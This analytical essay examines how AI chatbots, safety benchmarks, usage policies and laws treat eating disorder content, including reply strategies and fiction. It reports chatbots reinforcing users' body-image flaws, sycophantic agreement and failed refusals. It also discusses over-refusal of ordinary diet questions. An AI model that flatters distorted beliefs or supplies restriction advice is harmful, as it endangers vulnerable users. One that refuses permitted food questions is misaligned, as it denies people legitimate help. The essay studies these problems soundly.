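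The paper's title attributes this weight loss to the community, but the study can't establish that. People join such a forum because they want to lose weight, and those who want it most may also post most. The study had no comparison group of similar people who stayed away. Of the 5,372 users who displayed these details, most gave only one measurement, so the analysis excluded them. Members who were losing weight may well have been keener to update their figures than members who weren't. The study does show that many members were getting thinner while they took part, which undercuts the claim that such forums are only places to vent.

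### Newer work on thinspiration

Researchers have since studied short videos and social media feeds. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch seven or eight minutes of either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos. Satisfaction with their bodies, on a nine-point scale, fell by 0.44 points in the pro-anorexia group and 0.17 in the neutral group, a difference of about a quarter of a point. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that answering questions about their bodies twice in a few minutes may have lowered scores in both groups. Most of the 838 women who agreed to take part did not finish, and many stopped at the questions about their bodies or eating, so the final sample may have lost the women most sensitive to the subject.

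In ordinary life the effects look similar in size. Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks (2026), in *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media*, asked 143 women to report on their phones for seven days what they had seen and how they felt right after using social media. Sixty-two said they had anorexia or bulimia. The women were sadder (*d* = 0.32) and less satisfied with their bodies (*d* = 0.26) after seeing thinspiration than at other times. They did not report restricting their food more on days when they saw more thinspiration.

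The study compared each woman with herself, so fixed differences between women can't explain the result. But a bad mood might have led some women to look for thinspiration or to notice it more. Women with an eating disorder saw thinspiration more often than the other women did, in 32% of their sessions compared with 13%, and their self-esteem dropped further afterwards.

Few studies have tested whether TikTok videos affect eating disorder symptoms. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a 2026 review, covers 22 experimental studies of TikTok content from 17 articles. Only two of the articles measured eating disorder symptoms, and both reported worse outcomes after videos about eating. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, conclude that experiments show short-term harm to body satisfaction and self-esteem, but that nobody knows whether sustained use makes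 eating disorders worse. One study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image in either direction, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. Another followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restriction, which suggests that disordered eating at least sometimes leads people to the content.

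Average effects may also understate the danger to vulnerable people. *Risk factors for eating disorders*, a rapid review, describes a pooled analysis of laboratory experiments in which idealised images had a small, statistically insignificant effect on body dissatisfaction overall and a larger one in high-risk groups. Yet Jett and colleagues excluded women with a history of an eating disorder, and Blackburn and Hogg removed a participant who disclosed one. These exclusions were ethical, but they mean that the experiments provide little evidence about the people safety policies are mainly meant to protect.

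Together, these studies make it very likely that pro-eating-disorder content temporarily lowers mood and body satisfaction, and fairly likely that it leads some people to eat less. It may well worsen an existing eating disorder, but nobody has shown this directly. All the studies used websites, images or videos. A chatbot's text might have a weaker effect because it has no pictures, or a stronger one because the chatbot responds to the reader personally.

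### Where safety schemes put it

Most published schemes have treated eating disorders as a kind of self-harm. MLCommons, a consortium that produces standard tests for AI systems, did so in its first AI safety benchmark. According to Winecoff and Klyman, the benchmark had an eating disorders category but limited it to content that encourages or enables "acts of intentional self-harm". The category explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors for eating disorders.

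The word "intentional" fits eating disorders badly, because someone who sees restriction as self-improvement does not intend harm, and a chatbot that helps them would not count as knowingly endorsing self-harm. Read strictly, a rule against intentional self-harm would allow much of the advice that worries clinicians.

Winecoff and Klyman also cite OpenAI's 2023 account of its moderation system as putting eating disorders under self-harm. OpenAI has since divided the self-harm category in its moderation tool by what the text does, with separate labels for stating an intention and for giving instructions. It lists eating disorders as an example under each label. Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta released in 2024, has a category for suicide and self-harm but none for eating disorders.

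KORA, a benchmark of the risks that chatbots pose to children, has a category called "Self-Harm & Eating Disorders", so the name at least shows that eating disorders are included. Korabench defines the category as content that promotes or normalises suicide, self-injury, eating disorders or harmful behaviour related to the body, as well as responses that deal with these subjects inadequately. This is broader than the MLCommons definition, because a chatbot can fail without encouraging anything, for example by cheerfully answering a child who has just described an eating disorder. Readers still could not tell from a single category score whether a chatbot did worse on eating disorders or on suicide.

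Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released with the model in February, covers eating disorders under a separate heading from suicide and self-harm. The eating disorders heading was probably new. Anthropic explains in the report that it was expanding the separate child safety discussion from earlier cards into a broader section on users' wellbeing.

Anthropic had not yet separated the underlying tests in the same way. Its tests for suicide and self-harm already included some prompts about eating disorders, and those prompts stayed there. For the new heading, the company's own specialists read responses, including some from experimental longer conversations, and described their findings without giving a score. Anthropic called this an initial step while it expanded its coverage.

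### How the law treats it

Legislators have also disagreed about whether laws should name eating disorders. Feldhege and colleagues mention at least one law that fines websites for hosting material promoting excessive thinness.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 explicitly names eating disorders in its top tier of content that services must keep from children. This tier consists of pornography and material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, deliberate self-injury or eating disorders. It also covers behaviours associated with an eating disorder, so a platform can't defend a post by arguing that its readers have no diagnosis. Parliament drafted these duties mainly for search engines and services that host users' posts, so they fit private chatbot conversations less well.

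California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, does not mention eating disorders. It requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. A court might decide that severe food restriction counts as self-harm, but until one does, a company could comply with the plain wording by building a good suicide protocol and doing nothing about eating disorders.

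A harm can also have its own name without being treated differently. The British Act lists suicide, self-injury and eating disorders separately, but the duty to protect children is the same for all three.

### The case for separating it

Safeguards for suicide mostly look for a crisis, and an eating disorder may never produce an obvious one. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis, which it defines as an acute, time-sensitive state, distinct from a long-term disorder. It sorted messages into suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking, plus a label for no crisis. If someone asked for a slightly stricter diet every week, each request might well be labeled no crisis. A chatbot whose only mental health safeguard worked this way would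 have a serious gap, though missing such cases isn't a flaw in a study of emergencies.

Anorexia can become a medical emergency without any change in the person's messages. In the studies that Lai and colleagues pooled, about four in five deaths were not suicides. A filter triggered only by suicidal language would give no warning of many of these deaths.

This argument supports watching for gradual change more than it supports any particular category. Depression and alcohol dependence can also worsen slowly, and a system that detects patterns across a conversation would help with those too. A separate category is useful mainly because it specifies which patterns the system should look for.

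Another argument is that the dangerous text often looks harmless. Almost nobody has an everyday reason to ask for instructions on self-injury, so a developer can block nearly all such requests while refusing few legitimate ones. But millions of people have good reasons to ask about diet and exercise, so a rule for eating disorders has to depend on who is asking and what they have already said.

I find this the most convincing reason for a separate written policy.

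Naming the category is not enough, because what it covers depends on how the developer defines it. The first MLCommons benchmark had an eating disorders category but excluded dieting advice.

Some users also want to stay ill, as the research on anorexia and identity suggests. This is not unique to eating disorders, since people who injure themselves may also value it as a way of coping, and suicidal people are often ambivalent. The tone of the requests is more distinctive. A filter trained to recognise despair may miss a cheerful, determined request for help reaching an unsafe goal, and an offer of crisis support may make little sense to someone who thinks they are doing well.

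The most practical argument is that safeguards for suicide may not carry over to eating disorders. Researchers at Northeastern University found that they did not, and Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6 gives a small example. The model was good at directing people to human help, as it was in conversations about suicide, but it frequently sent them to the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which closed in 2023. Anthropic changed its own chatbot's instructions to recommend a working helpline and advised other companies that build on Claude to do the same.

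That problem was reported only when a review looked specifically at eating disorder conversations. A combined score can hide even a large failure. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a self-harm test concern eating disorders. A model that fails half of those 50 and passes everything else still scores 97.5%. A combined score would also have hidden the gap between eating disorders and self-harm in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test of ChatGPT, whether or not that gap was real.

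### What separation costs

Every category needs a definition, test prompts, people who can judge the replies, and somebody to keep it all up to date. The obsolete helpline shows how easily material can fall out of date. The need for expert judges is a particular problem for this category. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which automated tools for detecting thinspiration routinely misread its sentiment compared with experts, so a developer can't add a new label and rely on software alone to apply it.

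Categories in long lists also tend to overlap. KORA has 25 categories, and two of them, "Developmental Inappropriateness" and "Cognitive Mismatch", share almost the same opening definition. A chatbot that helped a child hide an eating disorder could fall under self-harm and eating disorders, under sycophancy, or under encouraging children to conceal things from their parents, so two careful graders could classify the same reply differently. This is a modest problem for a company that already maintains dozens of tests, and splitting an existing set of prompts takes much less work than writing a new one.

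Over-refusal is a more serious drawback. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for pro-eating-disorder content, and a new filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about eleven in twelve flagged messages would be harmless. Many of these would probably come from people describing their own recovery, since their messages most resemble harmful ones. Feuston and colleagues documented how much it can hurt such people to have their writing removed.

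A joint category can also cause over-refusal, because it still has to flag some messages about eating disorders and may apply a threshold that the developer chose with suicide in mind. With a separate category, the developer can set a different threshold for eating disorders and measure how often the model refuses benign messages about them. Over-refusal then rises or falls depending on how well the developer uses that information. Separation makes it worse mainly when the developer adds a new filter on top of the old one and doesn't test the two together.

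The overlap with self-harm is the best reason not to separate the two subjects completely. Suicide caused about a fifth of the deaths that Lai and colleagues counted, and research on Instagram found that posts with altered pro-eating-disorder tags often discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts. A system that recognised such a message only as an eating disorder problem might offer treatment advice and overlook an immediate danger. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had their classifier give each message only the best-fitting label. That is reasonable for sorting research data, but a deployed chatbot that did the same could miss one of two risks in a message.

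Developers can avoid this by allowing a message to have several labels and prioritizing any signs of suicide risk. They can also keep eating disorders within a broader self-harm family but define them and report their scores separately. This would reveal most of the failures that a combined score hides, without requiring a chatbot to decide which of two illnesses a distressed person is talking about.

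## How should a model respond to a request for it?

A model that recognises a dangerous request still has to reply, and the person reading may be ill. The right reply depends on what they asked and what they have revealed about themselves, so a harmless question can need a careful answer if, for example, the person has disclosed an eating disorder. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) varied these two factors separately in *Food Noise & False Safety*. They built each test message from a context, such as a general wish to eat well or a disclosed eating disorder, and a request, and made each part either neutral or risky.

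### Four kinds of reply

A refusal declines the request and supplies none of the content. It is the easiest reply to specify, but refusals vary a lot in how they treat the user. Wang and colleagues graded chatbots' answers to questions from an eating disorder forum, and used "refusal" only for flat, generic replies that declined to help. They excluded these from the safety score and reported them separately. They gave full marks to replies that avoided the harm and still engaged with the person. This seems sensible, because otherwise a model could look perfectly safe by never discussing food.

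A model can redirect a request by declining the harmful part and offering something that serves a legitimate purpose behind the request. If a teenager wants to hide missed meals from their parents because every dinner ends in an argument, the model can decline to help with the hiding and offer to help work out what to say to the parents. If a novelist asks for pro-eating-disorder content, the model might offer a scene that doesn't promote eating disorders or give instructions for disordered eating.

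A limited safe answer responds to the question but omits details that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as targets, strict rules and rankings of foods. A partial refusal can look similar but still contains those details. Wang and colleagues judged each answer by its likely effect on a vulnerable reader, whatever its tone, and did not excuse harmful advice that came with a disclaimer.

The remaining option is a supportive conversation, in which the model acknowledges how the person feels, asks about it, and offers a way to get help from another person. The model can combine this with any of the other replies.

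A reply can also get worse as it goes on. Winecoff and Klyman reproduce a November 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT first steered a user towards a broader view of body image, then encouraged them to keep thinking about their supposed flaw.

### Four cases

A model should refuse any open request for instructions in restriction, purging or concealment, whoever is asking. Some users say that they are clinicians, that a specialist has approved the plan, or that the question is for a friend. Pucci and colleagues treat such claims as a sign of risk, since people with eating disorders may give misleading information about themselves. A real clinician can consult textbooks and colleagues, and loses little from the refusal. The model also shouldn't list what it is leaving out, because the user could then search for it. It can say that it won't help with this and offer to talk about what is going on.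 Pucci and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024, and none refused consistently, even where clinicians would consider any compliant answer unsafe.

An ordinary diet question should usually get an answer. Wang and colleagues argue that indiscriminately rejecting questions about food, exercise or appearance treats normal concerns as illness and denies people useful guidance. A model can suggest regular meals, variety and a few recipes without setting numerical targets. Leaving out numbers may also make the answer more accurate. Patrisia Nikolaou, a clinical psychologist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that energy needs depend on age, activity and health, so nobody can prescribe one amount for everyone.

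The wording of a diet answer also matters, though it is hard to say how much. Pucci and colleagues found language linked to "food noise" (persistent, unwanted thoughts about food) in nearly every reply that complied with a request, even when the request was neutral. But their word lists included common healthy foods and cooking methods, so almost any recipe would count. The finding is more worrying for language about restriction or about good and bad foods, which a model can easily avoid.

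Winecoff and Klyman's examples of possible risk include a reply in which Claude explained body mass index with a caveat. They are right that the explanation could reinforce a rigid idea of health. But refusing to explain such a common medical measure would frustrate students and patients and do very little to protect anyone.

When someone discloses an eating disorder and then asks an ordinary question, a generic answer is inadequate, but a refusal would punish them for being honest. Suppose a person with anorexia asks whether they are allowed to eat some everyday food. Answering only "yes" would be accurate, but it would make the chatbot the authority that grants permission, and the person may come back before every meal. The model could say yes briefly, then ask what makes the food feel forbidden and whether anyone is helping them with meals. If they have a plan from a dietitian, the model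 should support it without offering to adjust it. If they mention fainting or chest pain, the model should direct them to urgent medical care before discussing food.

All of these replies should be more cautious if the user is probably a minor. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists body image, disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care with users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to help conceal harm, and should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. So if a 14-year-old asks how to lose weight, the model should probably talk with them about why they want to and suggest seeing a doctor with a parent, whereas it might give an adult general advice.

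The user's age is often unknown. OpenAI planned to apply its rules for teenagers whenever it was unsure, and to let adults prove their age. Since August 2026 it has automatically moved users it believes are under 18 into a separate version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that this version handles extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting more cautiously, but that OpenAI cannot guarantee every response will be appropriate.

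OpenAI is also adding notifications about eating disorders for parents who have linked their account to their child's, while limiting what it shares. This could get some teenagers into treatment sooner, but it could also lead others to stop confiding in ChatGPT or switch to a chatbot without this feature.

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over. It reviews conversations in which users say they are younger, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. When a 15-year-old reveals their age and their illness in a message, Claude must still answer it. If Anthropic then disables the account, the teenager may feel sent away, as Marie did when a calorie-tracking service closed hers.

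### What developers want from their models

Developers' usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model, are clearest about explicit requests for instructions and give little guidance on ordinary questions about food, such as what to eat for breakfast. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid using its services to promote or facilitate disordered eating, or to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors. Anthropic's usage policy bans promoting or glamorising self-harm, including disordered eating. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders.

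OpenAI addresses harder cases in its *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), a public description of how its models should behave. The company aims both to give users as much freedom as is safe and to minimise harm. It recognises that these aims conflict when a user asks for self-harm instructions, and says a model should respond to such requests with a refusal or a "safe completion".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegality, while tone and level of detail are defaults. A user can therefore ask ChatGPT to be blunt about their diet but cannot use that request to get dangerous instructions. OpenAI also discourages moralising. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the wrong reply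 begins with ethical questions. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for a lunch recipe should get it without a talk about body image.

OpenAI says a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter a good deal in cases such as a user at a healthy weight asking for help because they are "too big". A model that accepts that premise endorses a distorted belief about the user's body before it offers any help.

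Anthropic's published guidance on how Claude should respond to people at risk is mostly about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and direct people to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. In tests of longer conversations, it checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Most of this transfers well to eating disorders. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best overall. For a diet question that many ordinary people and a few vulnerable ones might send, this favours a limited, safe answer.

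These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes the behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that advises families on technology, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It judged them unsafe for the full range of young people's mental health conditions, among which it includes eating disorders, although their responses to explicit talk of suicide had improved.

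### Safe completions

Safety training used to centre on teaching the model to comply with requests that seemed harmless and refuse the rest. This works poorly when a request is worded innocently but its purpose is unknown. If the model judges a diet question harmless, that judgment places no limits on what the answer contains.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5. This method trains the model on the safety of its output. The model writes answers to a prompt, and graders score each answer for helpfulness and for compliance with a safety policy. The reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why the model can't and offering a safe alternative. The next month, OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to match.

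These invented scores show how the method might treat four answers to a request for a dangerously restrictive diet:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full diet | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A warning, then the full diet | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A decline, with safe advice and an offer of support | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that gives no reward for a harmful answer, even one with a warning attached. The training therefore doesn't encourage partial refusals of this kind, which made up most of the harmful replies in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2023 test. A bare refusal gets a small reward, and a safe, useful answer gets the largest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was more helpful than an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

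The result of training depends on the policy used to score safety. If the policy covers only intentional self-harm, a grader may give full marks for safety to a response that offers a harsh diet for "getting healthy", and training will then reinforce such responses.

Safe completions also suit eating disorders less well than the subjects OpenAI mainly had in mind, such as biology and cybersecurity. In those fields, a general explanation is usually safe and the danger comes from detail. For someone with anorexia, a general remark that eating less is healthy may do harm even without detail. The grader would have to consider how a vulnerable person might take the answer, which is much harder than checking it for instructions.

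### How clinicians would say it

Savannah Erwin, one of the psychologists in Winecoff and Klyman's study, said that clinicians avoid logical arguments with an illogical illness. If a patient demands to know why they need so much food, Erwin might remark that they sound unsure how to nourish themselves, then ask, "What does it mean to give yourself nourishment?" Listing facts about metabolism would invite a rebuttal that the patient has probably rehearsed.

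Psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author argue in *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that validation helps with some problems but often accelerates eating disorders. They want chatbots to replace flattery with reality testing (checking a belief against the facts).

A model can do a modest amount of reality testing without starting the kind of argument that Erwin avoids. It can say once that it doesn't share the user's view of their body, then ask about the fear behind that view. If the user disputes the point, the model needn't concede it or produce more evidence. OpenAI gave its models similar guidance for delusions and mania in October 2025, when it added examples that acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

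Another approach is to side with the person against the illness. Brittany Matheson tells patients that their illness will never be satisfied with them, however hard they try. This could help someone exhausted by the disorder, but it might alienate someone who regards anorexia as part of who they are. A clinician can judge how a patient sees the illness, but a chatbot would do better to ask, and to use the person's own language only where that doesn't glorify the illness.

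Warmth and disagreement are hard to train together. Anthropic gave its since-replaced Claude 4.5 models older conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, and measured how often they corrected course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so a perfect model might score below 100%. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. A developer cannot simply train a model to disagree more, because a user who expects judgement may leave at the first sign of it.

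A model should reserve Erwin's therapeutic approach for users who have shown distress or disclosed an illness. A user who asks how long to roast a chicken does not need a question about nourishment. Even with distressed or ill users, a chatbot can only imitate part of the approach, because it cannot see the patient or follow up the next week.

### Weight-loss advice for a stranger

Winecoff and Klyman's experts disagreed about weight-loss advice, so developers have to choose a default for users they know nothing about. The case for giving such advice is that most people who ask are not ill. Some have medical reasons to lose weight, and a refusal implies that something is wrong with them for asking.

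The case against giving detailed weight-loss advice is that it could badly hurt a small group. Suppose one reader in twenty is vulnerable, which is about the top of the American Psychiatric Association's estimate for the population. Detailed advice then does net harm if it hurts that reader more than nineteen times as much as it helps each of the others. People who ask about weight loss are probably vulnerable more often than average. If one in ten of them is vulnerable, the advice does net harm when it hurts that person more than nine times as much as it helps each of the others.

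Eating disorders can be fatal, and generic diet tips are only modestly useful, so numerical targets and deadlines could plausibly fail this test. A suggestion to eat regular meals or talk to a doctor almost certainly passes it. Aaron Flores, the dietitian in the group, said that much of what people accept as truth about weight loss isn't effective at all. If he is right, users lose even less when a model withholds it.

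Most of this information is easy to find with a web search, which is one objection to withholding it. But for the same reason, ordinary readers lose little when a chatbot leaves out the numbers. A chatbot can also adjust the target each time a user comes back, which a web page does not do.

A limited, safe answer seems the best default when the model has no background information about an adult user. Someone with a medical reason to lose weight can get a target from a clinician who knows their history.

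### Does refusal push people away?

People with eating disorders often feel ashamed, and a refusal may confirm that what they said was unspeakable. According to Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition that develops guidance for the industry, many users who rely on chatbots as their main or only mental health support have no diagnosis or have never been in treatment. Several of Winecoff and Klyman's experts thought that a chatbot could help such people notice early symptoms, or think about seeking help before they felt ready to tell anyone. A chatbot can't do this if it ends the conversation at the first mention of purging. A user turned away by a careful chatbot may also find one of the chatbot characters that people have built to encourage anorexia.

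Frances and his co-author advise patients with eating disorders to avoid AI therapists and companions until somebody builds a safe one for eating disorders. Richard Lopez, a psychologist in Winecoff and Klyman's study, thought that when a young person is venting in a very negative spiral, the tool "should just stop working at that point".

Lopez is right that the model has to stop mirroring the user's mood. But suddenly going silent is harsh when a young person has just called themselves a failure and nobody is there to notice how they take it. The model could instead say that it is worried and suggest a particular person to contact now. The advice to avoid chatbots altogether may be sound for patients, but it doesn't help a developer whose users have already ignored it.

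The evidence that rejection hurts comes mainly from people who lost posts or accounts to moderation. A private refusal may hurt less than losing a diary or a community, and a model can decline to write instructions while still asking how the person is and inviting them to keep talking. The objection is therefore strongest against flat refusals.

### What adults are owed

OpenAI and Anthropic both give weight to adults' right to run their own lives. Anthropic says in its constitution that when a legal activity endangers only the person doing it, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. Adults fast for religious reasons, cut weight for sport, and make other choices that a cautious doctor would discourage. Treating them all as patients would be insulting and often mistaken.

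The usual reply, that anorexia distorts the wish itself, is partly true, and a model that helps with the illness serves only one of a patient's conflicting wishes. But taken too far, this reply would let a diagnosis cancel someone's right to be heard. A model could then override anything they said, and the people whom Feuston, Taylor and Piper interviewed had often been overridden.

The dispute is smaller once we distinguish interfering with people from declining to help them. An adult with an eating disorder is entitled to discuss it frankly, to ask what it does to the body, and to turn down a helpline without being reminded of it in every message. But refusing to write them a starvation plan doesn't force them to do anything, and they have no right to have a company's software write one.

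Harm reduction is harder because a refusal might be dangerous. If someone is going to purge tonight whatever anyone says, information that lowers the risk could save their life. Erin McAweeney of Graphika warned that removing all content about eating disorders would also remove "really important harm reduction content". But advice on doing something less dangerously is still advice on doing it. A reader with an eating disorder may take it as permission, and another reader may learn a behaviour they had never tried.

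Some of the information is much less risky than the rest because it doesn't make the behaviour easier to continue. A model can describe the symptoms that need emergency care, explain that serious heart problems can occur at any body size, and urge the person to see a doctor even if they don't intend to stop. Advice that adjusts the behaviour itself should come from a clinician who can examine the person and change the advice if they get worse. Moderators closely oversaw harm reduction advice even on the Reddit forum that allowed it, whereas most chatbot conversations have no human overseer.

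## Can a model write fiction about eating disorders safely?

A user who can't get a starvation plan from a chatbot may ask instead for a story about someone who is starving. A novelist, a student with a creative writing assignment, or someone trying to make sense of their own illness may ask for the same kind of story. A developer could avoid telling these users apart by training the model to decline all fiction about eating disorders, but that would turn away many people with good reasons to ask.

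### Why a ban would be wrong

Eating disorders are an established subject of novels, memoirs and poems. Troscianko's *Literary reading and eating disorders* (2018) surveyed 773 people who had experienced an eating disorder, and found that 69% had looked for a book to help them with it and half had been recommended one.

People who have been ill also write these books. *Writing disorder* studies four anorexia memoirs whose authors describe writing that helped keep them ill, but also writing that gave them insight into their own thinking and played a part in recovery. A model that refused to help with such a draft would treat its author much as Instagram treated the woman whose recovery photograph it removed.

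Under its Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to translate, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even when the text is sensitive, provided the model adds no new disallowed material. This permission doesn't override the other safety rules. A model could therefore tidy the prose of a recovery memoir, but it shouldn't add details about how the author restricted her food.

### What readers say these books did to them

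The same survey gives the best reason for caution. Troscianko, a literary scholar at the University of Oxford, ran it online for twelve weeks with Beat, the UK's leading eating disorder charity. It had 885 respondents, nearly all women. Those who had experienced an eating disorder rated how much different kinds of books had helped or harmed them in dealing with it, and roughly 400 people answered each question.

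| Kind of book | Rated helpful | Rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help books about eating disorders | 87% | 51% |
| Memoirs and biographies about eating disorders | 77% | 73% |
| Fiction about eating disorders | 50% | 64% |
| Other non-fiction | 53% | 35% |
| Other fiction | 44% | 32% |

Fiction about eating disorders was the only kind with a higher percentage of harmful ratings than helpful ones. Troscianko also asked respondents how this fiction and the other fiction they usually read affected them, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). For mood, the average was −1.3 for fiction about eating disorders and +1.1 for other fiction. For feelings about their bodies, the averages were −1.5 and almost zero, respectively. Of the 365 people who had read fiction about eating disorders, 243 said it had made their eating or exercise habits worse, and 59 of those called the change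 major.

This fits poorly with the usual theory of therapeutic reading, which holds that a story helps most when the character's situation resembles the reader's. It also suggests that when someone with an eating disorder asks a chatbot for a story to cheer them up, a story about another subject is probably the better choice.

The written comments help explain the ratings. Eighteen people volunteered that they had deliberately sought out books about eating disorders to make themselves more ill. Others described reading selectively. One wrote that the illness "screens out that information about pain and suffering" and keeps the parts about success and control. Another said *The Hobbit* just made them want food. *Fiction reading for good or ill* (Troscianko, 2018) quotes a respondent who restricted food or exercised more for a few days after reading stories about eating disorders, and another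 who found reading "completely invaluable" as therapy.

All of this is based on what people remember and believe about their own reading. The most severely ill may have read the most about eating disorders, and people who answer a long survey about books presumably care about books more than most. So the survey can't show that the fiction caused the harm. The eighteen people's accounts are still hard to dismiss, because they described what they had used the books for.

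Healthy readers may be much less affected. Seaber's *Reading Disorders* (2016) describes a 2006 experiment in which healthy college women read a well-known anorexia memoir that critics and patients have often accused of making people worse. Their eating attitudes and behaviour did not change significantly on any of three measures. The two results are compatible if people with an eating disorder read the same pages differently, as the survey comments also suggest. Healthy volunteers would then be a poor guide to how vulnerable readers respond, as in the experiments on websites and videos.

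### A memoir tested before publication

Troscianko later wrote a memoir of her anorexia and recovery, *The Hungry Anorexic*. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Author measures memoir's potential impacts on readers with eating disorders*, she worried that it might do more harm than good, so she tested it before deciding whether to publish. Tabitha Farrar, a recovery coach, had already decided never to publish a memoir she had written because she thought it would trigger many readers.

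In *Ethics-testing an eating disorder recovery memoir*, Troscianko, Riestra-Camacho and Carney (2024) randomly assigned women with a restrictive eating disorder to read either a recovery memoir or *Ten Zen Questions*, a book about meditation and consciousness. Sixty-five women finished the reading, but one returned her last questionnaire too late to be analysed. The women completed a standard questionnaire on the severity of their illness and another on their attitude to recovery, both a week before reading and two weeks after. The researchers told the university's ethics board in advance that they would stop publication only if severity scores in the memoir group worsened by a large margin (*d* above 0.8).

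Neither group got worse. Both improved on both questionnaires, with no significant difference between the two books, and Troscianko decided to publish.

That is only somewhat reassuring. A moderate harm would have fallen below the threshold of 0.8, and with only 64 readers the study could easily have missed one. If the groups were equal in size, it had less than a four-in-five chance of detecting any difference smaller than about 0.7. Of the 181 women recruited, 116 dropped out, though mostly before they began reading. The researchers also excluded anyone very underweight. More of the memoir readers were getting professional support (22, against 12 in the other group), which might have hidden some harm from the book. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, so the improvement may have come from treatment, the passage of time or simply taking part.

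Troscianko and colleagues suspect that asking readers questions as they read helped. At six points in each book, readers had to write how their day was going, how they felt about their illness and what they thought of the section. A chatbot could easily ask similar questions after a story, but whether that would protect anyone is unknown.

The researchers also monitored the answers and contacted three readers who seemed to be struggling or worried. One had read the memoir and thought it would trigger other people. Only one of the three said she felt triggered herself, and she had been reading about Zen. No author can write a text that is safe for everyone, and it would be unreasonable to hold a model to that standard.

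The way Troscianko wrote the memoir is more useful to a developer than the result. Most eating disorder memoirs describe the illness at much greater length than recovery, so she gave each about half the book. She also wrote much of it as a dialogue between parts of her own mind, so that the voice of the illness could make its case but was always answered. Some readers found this compelling, and about as many found it confusing or irritating. One said the second voice reminded her of rationality. Another answered its questions as she read, and noticed that her answers had changed since she was most ill.

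### How depiction becomes promotion

Usable methods and numbers are the clearest marks of promotion in fiction, because a reader can use a page that works as instructions without the rest of the novel, and nothing elsewhere in the book can fix that. Charities that advise writers agree about these details for the same reason. Beat's *Eating Disorder Media Guidelines* discourage mentions of specific weights, amounts eaten and particular behaviours, and NEDIC, a Canadian information centre, warns against the same details. In *12 tips for writing about eating disorders with nuance and care*, published in a newsletter for writers, Mallary worries that such details could make a story feel like a guidebook, and adds that they make eating disorders seem to be all about weight and counting.

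Numbers also give readers something to compete with. Bodywhys' *Media Guidelines*, from Ireland, warn that details of one person's behaviour can suggest to other people with eating disorders that their own experience is less valid. One reader in Troscianko's survey felt inadequate beside a character and wrote that "the book just changed the goalposts". A story without numbers can have the same effect, for example if it ranks the patients on a ward by how ill they are and presents the sickest as admirable.

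Rewards are harder to judge, because the illness does offer some. Many people with anorexia say that it gives them confidence and a sense of skill, and a story that left this out would be false. The judgment depends on whether the story endorses what the character believes. A story can depict a girl who believes that getting thinner will make people love her. But if she gets thinner, the boy who ignored her falls in love with her, and nothing complicates this, the plot has endorsed her belief. A narrator can also do this in a phrase, for example by praising her willpower and self-control, which is NEDIC's example of language to avoid.

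Promotional writing also tends to address the reader directly. If a character urges a friend to skip a meal, the friend can object within the scene. But a narrator who invites "you" to join her is recruiting the reader, with no other character there to object.

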